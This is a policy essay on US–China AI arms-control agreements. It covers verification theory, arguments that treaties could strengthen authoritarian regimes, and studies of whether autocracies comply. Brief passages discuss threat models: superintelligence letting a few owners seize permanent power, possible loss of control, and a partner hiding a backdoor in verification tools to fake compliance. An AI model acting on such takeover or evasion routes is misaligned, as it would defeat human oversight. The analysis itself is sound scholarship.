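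Nuclear technology shows why the two ratings have to be separate. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Vaynman and Volpe found only one arms control agreement on a technology in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

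Vaynman and Volpe also differ from Coe and Vaynman on the 1972 missile agreement. They argue that better satellites mattered less than the Soviet decision to put military missiles in hardened underground silos, which made them look different from space-launch rockets. Both changes could have helped. But if Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors will do little to help monitor AI while its military and civilian forms look the same.

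Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that any sign of military purpose would be hidden in a system's code, so a monitor would need access to its inner workings. AI also meets their other criteria for the dead zone. Developers can use the same chips and training methods for an office assistant and for a system that analyses intelligence, and an army can adopt a civilian model much faster than a factory can switch from cars to tanks. Integration is also high because businesses, laboratories and armed forces all use AI, and copying a finished model costs little, so an inspector who studied one system closely might learn about many others.

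This is a prediction, since AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, as electricity does, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They say that most of the excluded technologies would belong in the dead zone, but that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of agreements on them would be weaker evidence. The study also relies on the researchers' own ratings, and only five of its cases fall in the dead zone.

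The prediction concerns military applications, and a limit on frontier training would pose a somewhat different problem. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote that the powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles. Monitors would not have had to tell civilian lorries from military ones, but the civilian economy would have lost its vehicles. Similarly, with a ceiling on compute in any training run, monitors would not have to determine what a model was for, but both countries would give up civilian benefits from larger models. High integration would still be a problem, because a data centre may run military or commercial work alongside the training, and monitoring could reveal it. Whether instruments could measure compute without doing so is an engineering question.

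For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession. Other states can often see what a state does with a weapon even if they cannot see what it owns, but they can respond only after the damage is done. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military operations takes this approach, but other states that saw an attack would usually not know whether a person or a program had decided to launch it.

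### Political volatility and the willingness to take a risk

Hostile governments sometimes agree to intrusive inspections despite this severe trade-off. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, explains this by arguing that political upheaval inside one country can make its rivals less sure of what it will do. A new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest may or may not alter foreign policy. Vaynman defines uncertainty as greatest when a government sees a 50% chance that its rival has a strong incentive to cheat, and lower at 10% or 90%, when the government has a firm opinion.

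The effect of upheaval depends on whether the governments trusted each other before. Those that did may have held back without a treaty. When they become less sure of each other, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light checks, such as reports on their own activities. Governments that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. Once they see a real chance that the rival will comply, they may risk one, but only with intrusive monitoring.

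An invented example shows how this works for hostile states. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 if the rival is honest, −2 if it cheats undetected, and 0 if inspectors catch it cheating. Inspections catch nine cheats in ten, but their expense and the secrets they expose lower the agreement's value by 0.25. If the rival has a 10% chance of being honest, the agreement is worth −0.33 with inspections and −1.7 without them. If the chance rises to 50%, it is worth 0.15 with inspections and −0.5 without. Even then the government doesn't trust its rival, but an agreement with inspections is worth trying.

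Vaynman's main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Ronald Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether Mikhail Gorbachev's new leadership meant to cooperate, while Soviet officials tried to interpret Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. Before the book, Vaynman tested the theory in a doctoral thesis, *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), using agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. But unrest may also push a government toward agreements by leaving it less money for weapons, so this result alone does not show that a rival's uncertainty was the cause.

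The theory is discouraging for anyone hoping for verified limits on AI soon. McBride and Thierer are confident that illiberal states will not keep their word, and Xi Jinping's long hold on power gives American officials little reason to revise such opinions. A change of leadership in Beijing might give them a reason, even if nobody knew whether the successor would be more cooperative. American elections may likewise lead Chinese officials to revise their opinions of the United States.

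### How the type of regime changes the calculation

None of these models has separate rules for democracies and autocracies. The threshold is A/(A + L) for both the United States and China, and Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies, not governments. Regime type matters when it changes one of the quantities in the calculation.

Secrecy changes two of them. A closed state has to admit inspectors to prove what a free press might reveal in an open one, and it has more secrets for them to find. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements to be easier between two open rivals than when one is closed. But democracies object to inspectors too. Britain's refusal is one example, and American officials between the wars also feared that inspections would show Japan too much about the Philippines' defences.

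A leader's personal danger is harder to fit into Coe and Vaynman's model, which treats each state as a single decision-maker. It does appear in their Iraq case, where the secrets at risk concerned the ruler's own safety. A Chinese data centre used only to train commercial models would probably hold few such secrets, but one that also ran police surveillance or censorship would hold many more. Coe and Vaynman expect states to resist inspection most at sites tied to internal security.

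If voters, courts or party colleagues at home would punish a leader for cheating, L rises and the monitor can accept a lower chance of detection. With A at nine times L, doubling L lowers the threshold from 90% to 82%. A personalist ruler would not face this extra punishment. None of these works models the difference, though statistical studies have tested whether autocracies keep their agreements less often.

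Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust, so even a government with hostile aims can be a party to an agreement, whereas in Vaynman's theory beliefs about a rival's intentions help determine whether governments try for an agreement at all. Upheaval in a personalist regime may make an agreement more likely in one way and less likely in another. Saddam faced coup plots and uprisings, which by Vaynman's theory should have made his enemies more willing to risk a deal, but the unrest also gave him more reason to fear inspectors.

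## Arguments that an agreement could strengthen an authoritarian government

An agreement could work as intended and still leave an authoritarian government harder to remove, or stronger compared with its democratic rivals. Critics have described six ways this might happen. Each argument has its own premises, so refuting one does not refute the others. Fewer of them apply to an agreement to set up a hotline than to an agreement to halt AI development.

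### Legitimation through partnership

A government gains standing when a powerful rival negotiates with it as an equal, and rulers who never face a free election need that standing more than elected ones do. If foreign negotiators also treat the regime's priorities as the whole country's, they help hide the people who disagree. If these claims are right, an AI agreement would strengthen the regime even if its terms were harmless.

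Wang (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument as applied to AI in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*. Wang, a human rights researcher, wrote the paper after Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails". She cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She accepts that many Chinese people find AI useful, but denies that the lack of public resistance shows consent. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that big-data surveillance and a planned national digital identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People can complain online about scams and lost jobs, but the government has crushed the independent groups, and imprisoned many of the lawyers, who might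 have turned those complaints into political pressure.

According to Wang, American officials bring the competing demands of courts, companies and campaigners to negotiations, while Chinese officials bring a single position. She argues that treating that position as everything China wants "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices". She adds that Beijing's definition of "AI safety" includes ideological control and regime security, so a joint promise to make AI safe could give censorship a foreign endorsement. In a short statement, HRF (2026), the Human Rights Foundation took up her argument and urged caution about any cooperation, but it added no new evidence.

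McBride and Thierer argue that agreements let authoritarian governments work together to weaken international norms. They say Russia and China have done this with rules for the internet.

Wang herself thinks that the dangers of military escalation, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI make some cooperation necessary, and her advice is about how to negotiate. An agreement that names specific dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, makes it hard to interpret "safety" as including censorship. China also has a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, and its leader already meets American presidents, so a technical agreement probably adds little to its standing, though it might add more to that of an isolated regime. Wang's examples show that the Chinese government silences its critics, but not that any earlier agreement helped it do so.

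The record on norms is mixed. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point to a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. They write that Chinese actors pushed telecommunications standards through an international body, and that the agreement gives them cover to impose those standards on foreign companies. But they consider such misuse the exception and say the most influential standards bodies still work well.

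### One-sided restraint

A closed state can hide violations of an agreement more easily than a democracy can. If both sign a limit on AI, the democracy may slow down while the autocracy secretly carries on, and the agreement would then help the autocracy catch up or pull ahead.

In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expected Beijing to sign agreements that made the United States less competitive, break them, and then demand further concessions in return for complying. Their best example is North Korea. China insists that it follows United Nations sanctions, including some it voted for, yet in 2022 the G7, the European Union and three other countries asked it to stop helping banned petroleum products reach the North. They also contrast China's climate pledges with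 its new coal plants, but do not name a pledge that the plants broke. The article is an opinion piece about failures, and they do not count the agreements that China has kept.

McBride and Thierer go further, claiming that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They cite no study of how often such nations comply. Their general reason is that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is in danger, which would apply to democracies too. They also concede that inspectors can monitor nuclear treaties effectively, because the goal is clear and the materials are scarce or hard to move. The Soviet Union, a one-party state, destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 treaty, so it is false that agreements in general never bind illiberal nations.

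The remaining, narrower claim is that nobody could monitor AI well enough. This concerns inspection more than regimes. If it is right, an agreement could not reliably constrain a democracy's secret programmes either, although leaks would make them harder to hide. McBride and Thierer also take China's refusal to sign a nonbinding document on military AI as a sign that illiberal countries are unlikely to join agreements. But a government that planned to sign everything and cheat would have had little reason to refuse a text with no penalties.

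For restraint to be one-sided, the cheating must also stay hidden long enough to matter. The argument is therefore strongest against an unverified promise to slow down. It barely applies to a hotline, because a hotline places no limits on either side.

### Transfer of know-how

Safety research and capability research overlap. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. The technique makes models safer and more useful. If joint research or inspections of data centres gave methods like this to an autocracy that trails in AI, its government would have better AI than it could have built alone, and some of that AI would help it rule. For example, a method that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make nerve gas could also stop it from discussing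 Tiananmen.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic offer a precedent from nuclear power. In 2006 China signed a technology agreement that put the American company Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor at the centre of its nuclear programme. Over the following decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor. This is a serious reason for caution about joint industrial projects, but it is less relevant to an agreement about safety procedures, which would not require anyone to build a reactor, or an AI model, in the other country.

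Much therefore depends on what the two sides share. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical safety work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They judged verification research and writing shared protocols to be less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

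| Area | What rivals might do together | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Develop ways to check claims, such as how much compute a training run used | Engineers may have to explain sensitive hardware, and a partner could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agree on procedures, such as how to define and report an AI incident | Little technical exposure, but governments can push for standards that favour their own companies |
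| Infrastructure | Share computing clusters or software for safety research | A partner could tamper with them or use them to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | Tests can reveal how to get more out of a model, or expose secrets about cyber or biological weapons |

By this ranking, the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September is fairly safe. Exchanging methods for testing advanced models, which Bessent said he expected, is riskier because evaluators look for ways to make models perform better. Simply telling a model to think step by step once improved results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could avoid most of the danger by working on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

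They also describe how states have limited leaks before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. (Such a lock also protects a ruler against his own officers, so even good safety technology can help a regime a little.) Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance.

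This is the best reply to the argument about know-how, but the ranking is a judgement, and nobody has measured how much any of these exchanges would leak. Singer, one of the paper's 22 authors, wants Britain to work with China on the gravest risks. The favourable assessment of verification also covers only research into it, not inspections, which could expose a data centre's security systems.

### A governing body that fixes today's powers in place

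A body that can stop dangerous AI training anywhere needs the consent of the states most able to carry out that training. Those states will want control over the body's rules, and with that control they can block rule changes that would weaken their own position. By agreeing to such a body, the United States could give the Chinese Communist Party a lasting veto over AI development.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a body in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the halt. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small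 so that it can change the agreement quickly. They would allow economic sanctions to get reluctant countries to join.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), described a scenario in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the reason for a world government, which then turns totalitarian. He wrote that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

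But a council for one technology is far from a world government. Washington and Beijing could each block the other, and each would keep its own army, economy and laws. A seat also belongs to a state, not to its rulers. The Soviet Union had a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council for more than four decades, but its Communist government still fell, and Russia took over the seat.

The reply is weaker for everyone else. The United States and China already have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so the council would initially recognise an existing imbalance. But MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades, and a country that became a major AI power in that time, democratic or not, would need the two founders to admit it. Fixed dates for reviewing the membership would help, if the founders agreed to them.

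### Tracking chips and researchers

Governments would have to enforce any strict limit on AI training domestically. Under MIRI's proposal, they would locate advanced chips, keep all but small clusters in monitored buildings, and interview researchers to check for forbidden work. A government can use the same registers, inspectors and interviews against people it dislikes, and in an authoritarian state no independent court will stop it. The treaty would oblige an autocracy to build new tools of control and give it a respectable reason to have them.

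The monitoring could also spread. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 powerful Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. They report that better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, an equally strict rule would have to cover a single chip after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers. They want to prohibit some AI research partly to prevent this, because they think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible. But the prohibition would mean monitoring people instead, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills.

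In China, these powers would add little to what the state can already do. Wang reports that the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to the American company Meta, and eventually blocked the deal. A government that can do this doesn't need a treaty to question a researcher. The new powers would make more difference in a weaker autocracy that had to build a monitoring system from scratch, or in a democracy whose laws now forbid one.

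Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is much more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and little could stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent that and give societies time to prepare. Scher and colleagues add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They think narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls could limit the abuse of any new powers.

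This answer assumes that someone would otherwise build superintelligence fairly soon, and that it would do what its owners wanted. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control such a system in time. On their view, the most likely result of continuing development is extinction, and dictatorship by a few owners is the danger only if their doubt about control is mistaken. The two arguments are compatible because a halt would prevent both outcomes. But a reader who thinks superintelligence is far away should give the comparison much less weight, because the halt would create its monitoring powers immediately.

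The safeguards are the weakest part of the proposal. The existing powers given as examples are American, and transparency and narrow legal limits depend on courts and a press that can enforce them. Multilateral controls would not protect a Chinese researcher from the Chinese government, which would sit on the council. MIRI's comparison also concerns permanent rule through superintelligence. Even if a halt prevented something far worse, an ordinary police state might grow somewhat stronger by using the models it already has.

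### Lock-in

Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders, and every dictator eventually dies. Advanced AI could remove both weaknesses if machines did the work of the police and the army and kept carrying out a ruler's wishes after his death. An agreement that also reduced pressure from abroad might leave nothing to bring the regime down.

The best-known work on this is Caplan's book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Summarising it on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, while Soviet repression eased after Stalin died and Chinese repression after Mao died. Asking whether this was inevitable or lucky, Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders picks successors who believe in the system. But as long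 as freer countries exist, the regime has to expose those successors to foreign ideas or fall dangerously behind. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helped solve the succession problem and any political movement toward world government.

Caplan wrote little about AI in that summary, but his reasoning suggests how an AI agreement might strengthen an authoritarian government. If limits on AI meant the government no longer feared falling behind, it would have one less reason to stay open. The effect would be partial, because the government would still have to compete in every other technology.

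*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Because computers can copy information without error, such an institution could preserve its founders' goals exactly and check its own members against the original copy. The paper argues that it could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This international agreement would hand over far more power than any AI treaty now under discussion.

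Estimates of the overall danger are rough. In the 2008 post, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. He added that anyone who feared for the future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% and calls its calculation highly simplified. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

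If the danger of lock-in is real, it is a reason to oppose some agreements and support others. An agreement that supplied a regime with advanced AI, or merged rival powers into one authority, would bring lock-in closer. A halt that worked would prevent anyone from obtaining the technology lock-in requires, so rulers would still need human helpers and heirs. Existing AI can still make a regime more durable during a halt. Wang argues that the more facial recognition and predictive policing a state deploys, the harder it is for citizens to organise against those tools. But this is already happening in China without an agreement, and a limit on frontier training would neither cause it nor stop it.

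### Concentration of power in democracies

Most of these arguments compare an authoritarian government that has signed an agreement with the same government without one. They mostly leave out what a race to build superintelligence might do to the democracy that wins it. A president or a company with an obedient superintelligence could use it to take over, because they would need fewer of the officials, soldiers and employees who can now refuse to go along with an abuse of power. Courts, elections and a free press make a takeover less likely in a democracy, but they were not designed to restrain a ruler who can do without most of the population.

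This lowers the value of winning the race. In the earlier worked example, an agreement was better than racing for anyone whose enmity, e, was below about 0.64. If there is a chance d that victory by one's own side ends in a concentration of power as bad as the rival's victory, the agreement is better when e is below 0.15/(0.235 − 0.085d). The threshold rises only to 0.69 if d is 20%, but to 0.78 if d is 50%.

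That calculation assumes that the agreement leaves d unchanged, but the agreement's effect on d matters more than the size of d. If d is 20% in a race and the agreement removes the danger altogether, because legislatures use the extra time to restrain whoever controls the technology, the agreement is better at every level of enmity up to 1. If the agreement doubles the danger to 40%, because it gives one office control over every large cluster of chips, the threshold falls to about 0.48. For someone who fears the Chinese Communist Party, the case for an agreement may therefore depend partly on who would run the monitoring in Washington.

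## Statistical studies of whether authoritarian states keep agreements

Critics of an AI agreement expect an authoritarian government to sign it and then cheat. Political scientists have tested that expectation in other fields, mainly trade, finance, human rights and arms control, by comparing which governments sign treaties and which keep them.

### Compliance and the selection problem

Researchers who study compliance statistically need a rule whose breach is easy to record. Financial rules suit this because a government either restricts certain foreign payments in a given year or it doesn't. Torture is much harder to count because it happens in secret.

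Even a perfect record of compliance would not show that a treaty changed anyone's behaviour. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties despite little enforcement. Governments choose which treaties to write and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and his colleagues compare them to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

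They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each threatens to raise its tariffs again if the other cheats. A threat to retaliate for two periods can sustain a cut of 5%. Even a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

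Downs and colleagues found that most American arms control agreements since 1945 were shallow. SALT II limited the number of missile launchers and bombers, but it allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, which was close to what both sides had planned. The agreements at the end of the Cold War went much deeper, and one cut strategic warheads by 40%. But the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet plans are a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. The 1987 missile treaty is therefore weaker evidence that an agreement can constrain an autocracy, although the Soviet Union did destroy the missiles it had declared.

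Treaties that demand more also tend to have stronger enforcement. In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between the two was 0.74.

### The dispute over IMF rules

The best-known attempt to separate the effect of a treaty from that of selection concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. It cannot formally withdraw, but the Fund does not reward countries for accepting or punish them for refusing.

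Beth Simmons studied records from 1967 to 1997 for up to 133 IMF members. Members that had accepted Article VIII, a legal commitment not to restrict payments, restricted them in 26% of the yearly records, compared with 76% for other members. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable causes, she estimated that countries that had accepted were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that a government that broke a legal promise would lose credibility with markets.

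Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. The IMF usually urges members to accept Article VIII only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. In those years they behaved much like countries that had already signed.

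Von Stein considers it unlikely that governments lifted restrictions early because they knew they would sign, in which case the treaty would deserve some of the credit. Restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which a government worried about its reputation would have avoided. Future signatories also differed from countries that never signed, and did so long before they had any reason to prepare.

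Her statistical model has one equation for signing and another for restricting payments. In simplified form, a country signs if θ + γw + μ is above zero, and restricts payments if α + βx + ε is above zero. Here w and x are conditions that researchers can measure, such as economic growth, while μ and ε are factors they cannot measure, such as how strongly a country's leaders believe in open markets. Leaders with stronger beliefs are more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, so μ and ε are negatively correlated. An ordinary regression therefore counts restraint that those leaders would have shown anyway as an effect of the treaty.

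Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53 for countries that had signed. Her separate equation for countries that had not signed gave −0.34, which could be due to chance. Once she allowed for these hidden causes, the legal promise had little constraining power of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen out governments that would not comply and constrain those that join. They accepted that selection bias is a problem, but objected that von Stein's method relies on strong statistical assumptions. They also argued that selection explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's. Both sides therefore agree that a good compliance record alone proves little, but they disagree about how much treaties constrain governments once selection is taken into account.

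Simmons also found that democracies complied with the IMF's rules less than autocracies did, which contradicts any general claim that only democracies keep their word. But the autocracies that accepted Article VIII may have been unusually committed to open payments, so the finding does not show that autocracies are more trustworthy.

### Which governments sign

A simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories makes Article VIII look better than it was, but selection can also make a treaty look worse. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, built a model in which an authoritarian government may sign the United Nations torture convention without intending to comply. In their data, highly authoritarian states that practised torture were more likely to sign human rights treaties than those that did not, and signing had little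 or no effect on the worst offenders. If torturers are more likely to sign, the simple comparison makes the treaty look useless or harmful even if it restrained a few of them.

The difference probably arises because the IMF generally did not let a country accept Article VIII while it still had restrictions, whereas a government could sign the torture convention while its police went on torturing prisoners.

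Autocracies sign some kinds of agreement more readily than democracies. Garriga (2009), in *Regime Type and Bilateral Treaty Formalization*, used data on bilateral treaties and found that pairs of autocracies were more likely to conclude them than other pairs of states. She argues that each legislature, court or party whose approval a leader needs narrows the range of deals the leader can accept. A ruler who needs few such approvals can also abandon an agreement more easily.

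*Free to Trade* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2000) found that from 1960 to 1990, two democracies had more open trade relations than a democracy and an autocracy. It attributes this to legislatures having a much larger role in democratic trade policy. *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992* (2000) reports that after 1945, states with similar regimes were more likely to become allies. The United States and China have different kinds of regime, and none of these studies suggests that such pairs find agreement easier.

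More recent work has made the democratic advantage look less general. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) examined membership of all formal international organisations from 1816 to 2023. Over the whole period, states that were more democratic belonged to more organisations. But within shorter periods, the link appeared mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, when many countries were becoming democracies, and was generally absent before 1945 and after 2000.

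Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, counted how often pairs of countries took joint positions in 1,567 documents from World Trade Organization (WTO) talks between 2000 and 2012. Democracies cooperated more only when the two countries traded heavily, including when the other country was an autocracy.

How long a ruler expects to stay in power also matters. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation* examines treaties signed between 1971 and 2009 that limit how governments may treat foreign investors. It finds that autocratic governments that expected to rule for a long time were more willing to give up some freedom of action in return for investment, while those that feared losing power wanted to keep the option of seizing investors' money. By that reasoning, Xi Jinping's long hold on power might make him more willing to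 accept an agreement that restricts him.

All these results concern who signs or takes part, and a government that signs eagerly may still cheat.

### Which autocracies keep their promises

Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, studied signing and compliance together and separated several kinds of autocracy. Regimes in which a single leader dominates a ruling party, which she calls "bossism", were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. The other autocracies differed little or not at all from democracies. Chyzh suggests that earlier studies found a democratic advantage because they treated all autocracies alike.

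Governments of every type were also more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to comply with it. Bosses' bad record may therefore be partly due to partners who expected them to cheat and so cheated too.

One explanation for the difference between autocracies is audience costs, the punishment a leader faces at home for backing down from a public commitment. Party bosses and generals can punish a leader by removing him, although scholars long assumed that only voters could impose audience costs. These elites can act only if the leader doesn't control the secret police and they can keep their jobs without him. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the KGB's support. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable, or they won't find his promise credible.

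Military threats offer a way to test the idea. If a leader would pay a high price for backing down, the target should take his threat more seriously and be less likely to respond with military action of its own. In data on 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999, the estimated chance of a military response depended on who made the threat:

| Government making the threat | Chance that the target responds militarily |
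|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which a ruling family shares power | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

These estimates allow for differences in military strength, geography, alliances and the subject of the dispute. The estimate for military regimes is too uncertain to show whether they differ from democracies. Personalist regimes clearly do worse, even after researchers allow for how autocratic they are overall.

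China's place in these statistics depends on whether the Communist Party can still check Xi. Researchers decide whether a regime is personalist partly by asking whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether people need his favour to get high office. If China is not personalist, it belongs with the single-party regimes, whose threats were as credible as those of democracies. If it is, it looks more like a regime run by one of Chyzh's bosses. Gulf monarchies in which the ruling family holds the main offices would fall in the more credible group.

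The evidence on audience costs is only indirectly about treaties. Everyone can see when a leader makes a public threat and then does nothing, but only a few officials might know about a secret AI project, and they might approve of it. The Politburo could punish Xi for a reckless breach that brought sanctions on China, but it would have little reason to punish a successful one.

### Arms control and nuclear weapons

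Research on arms control is more relevant, but there is less of it. Tobias Risse made the first global statistical study of how a state's level of liberal democracy relates to its support for arms control. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, he found that democracies support controls on conventional weapons whoever proposes them, but support nuclear controls only when democracies lead the effort. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, a Chinese proposal may win less support from democracies than the same text from Britain. In separate work, Risse found that weaker states facing stronger rivals are reluctant to support arms control. Both results concern support for agreements, so they don't show which governments would comply.

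The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. After trying to account for the fact that states with no interest in the bomb are more likely to join, they found that states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This result is more encouraging for arms control than von Stein's, and it concerns a weapon with enormous strategic value. But the treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals, so the result is mostly about states that were behind in nuclear weapons. That makes it more relevant to whether the Gulf monarchies would accept limits on AI than to whether China or the United States would.

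Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictators were substantially more likely than other rulers to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that such rulers have more reason to want the bomb and face fewer people who can stop them. This fits Chyzh's finding about bosses, although wanting a weapon is different from breaking a promise not to build it.

### An experiment with officials

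An experiment can avoid the selection problem by assigning treaty features at random. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, designed one for about 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, including democracies and autocracies in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The bureaucrats work in ministries and state agencies across ten policy areas.

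Each official sees several hypothetical treaties. The researchers vary each treaty's subject, the values it represents, how it is enforced, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. They measure how these features change the official's preference for complying. They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially when a treaty concerns social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap when the treaty is technical, respects national autonomy, and most other autocracies comply with it.

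Only an abstract is public, and it contains these expectations but no results. If they are right, autocratic officials would prefer an AI agreement limited to technical safety over one that also mentioned free expression. But the experiment would measure only officials' preferences, and in a closed state their superiors would probably decide whether to cheat on an important agreement.

### Where the studies agree and clash

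These studies do not support a simple rule that democracies keep agreements and autocracies break them. Democracies comply better than autocracies in trade, about as well as most autocracies in Chyzh's data, and worse in Simmons's IMF data. Several results also suggest that compliance varies among autocracies and is worst under rulers who answer to nobody.

This second pattern is not universal. Tarlea and Weiler expected party-led autocracies to cooperate more than others in trade talks and found only negligible differences. Domestic checks may matter more for compliance than for bargaining, because a ruler who breaks a treaty needs to avoid being punished for it, whereas the trade negotiators were taking positions in public. Researchers also classify autocracies differently, so a leader who counts as a boss in one data set may count as an ordinary party leader in another.

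### From trade and finance to a decisive technology

A statistical study averages over many countries and years, but an agreement on frontier AI might depend on two governments. Even if single-party regimes kept 90% of their treaties, the ones they broke could be those where cheating gained them the most. A limit on training advanced models would probably be one of these, because a government could gain far more by breaking it than by restricting payments for a year.

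Retaliation also works differently in AI agreements than in trade agreements. In the tariff model, a cheater gains for one period and then suffers when the other side retaliates. Downs and colleagues note that as trade rules grew stricter, governments strengthened enforcement and designed the WTO to authorise retaliation almost automatically. Since December 2019, however, the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases, so a country that loses a case can block retaliation by appealing. But if a secret AI project gave its owner a lasting advantage, the other side might no longer be able to retaliate at all. The trade evidence is therefore more useful for agreements on chip sales, where the seller can stop deliveries, than for an agreement to halt superintelligence development.

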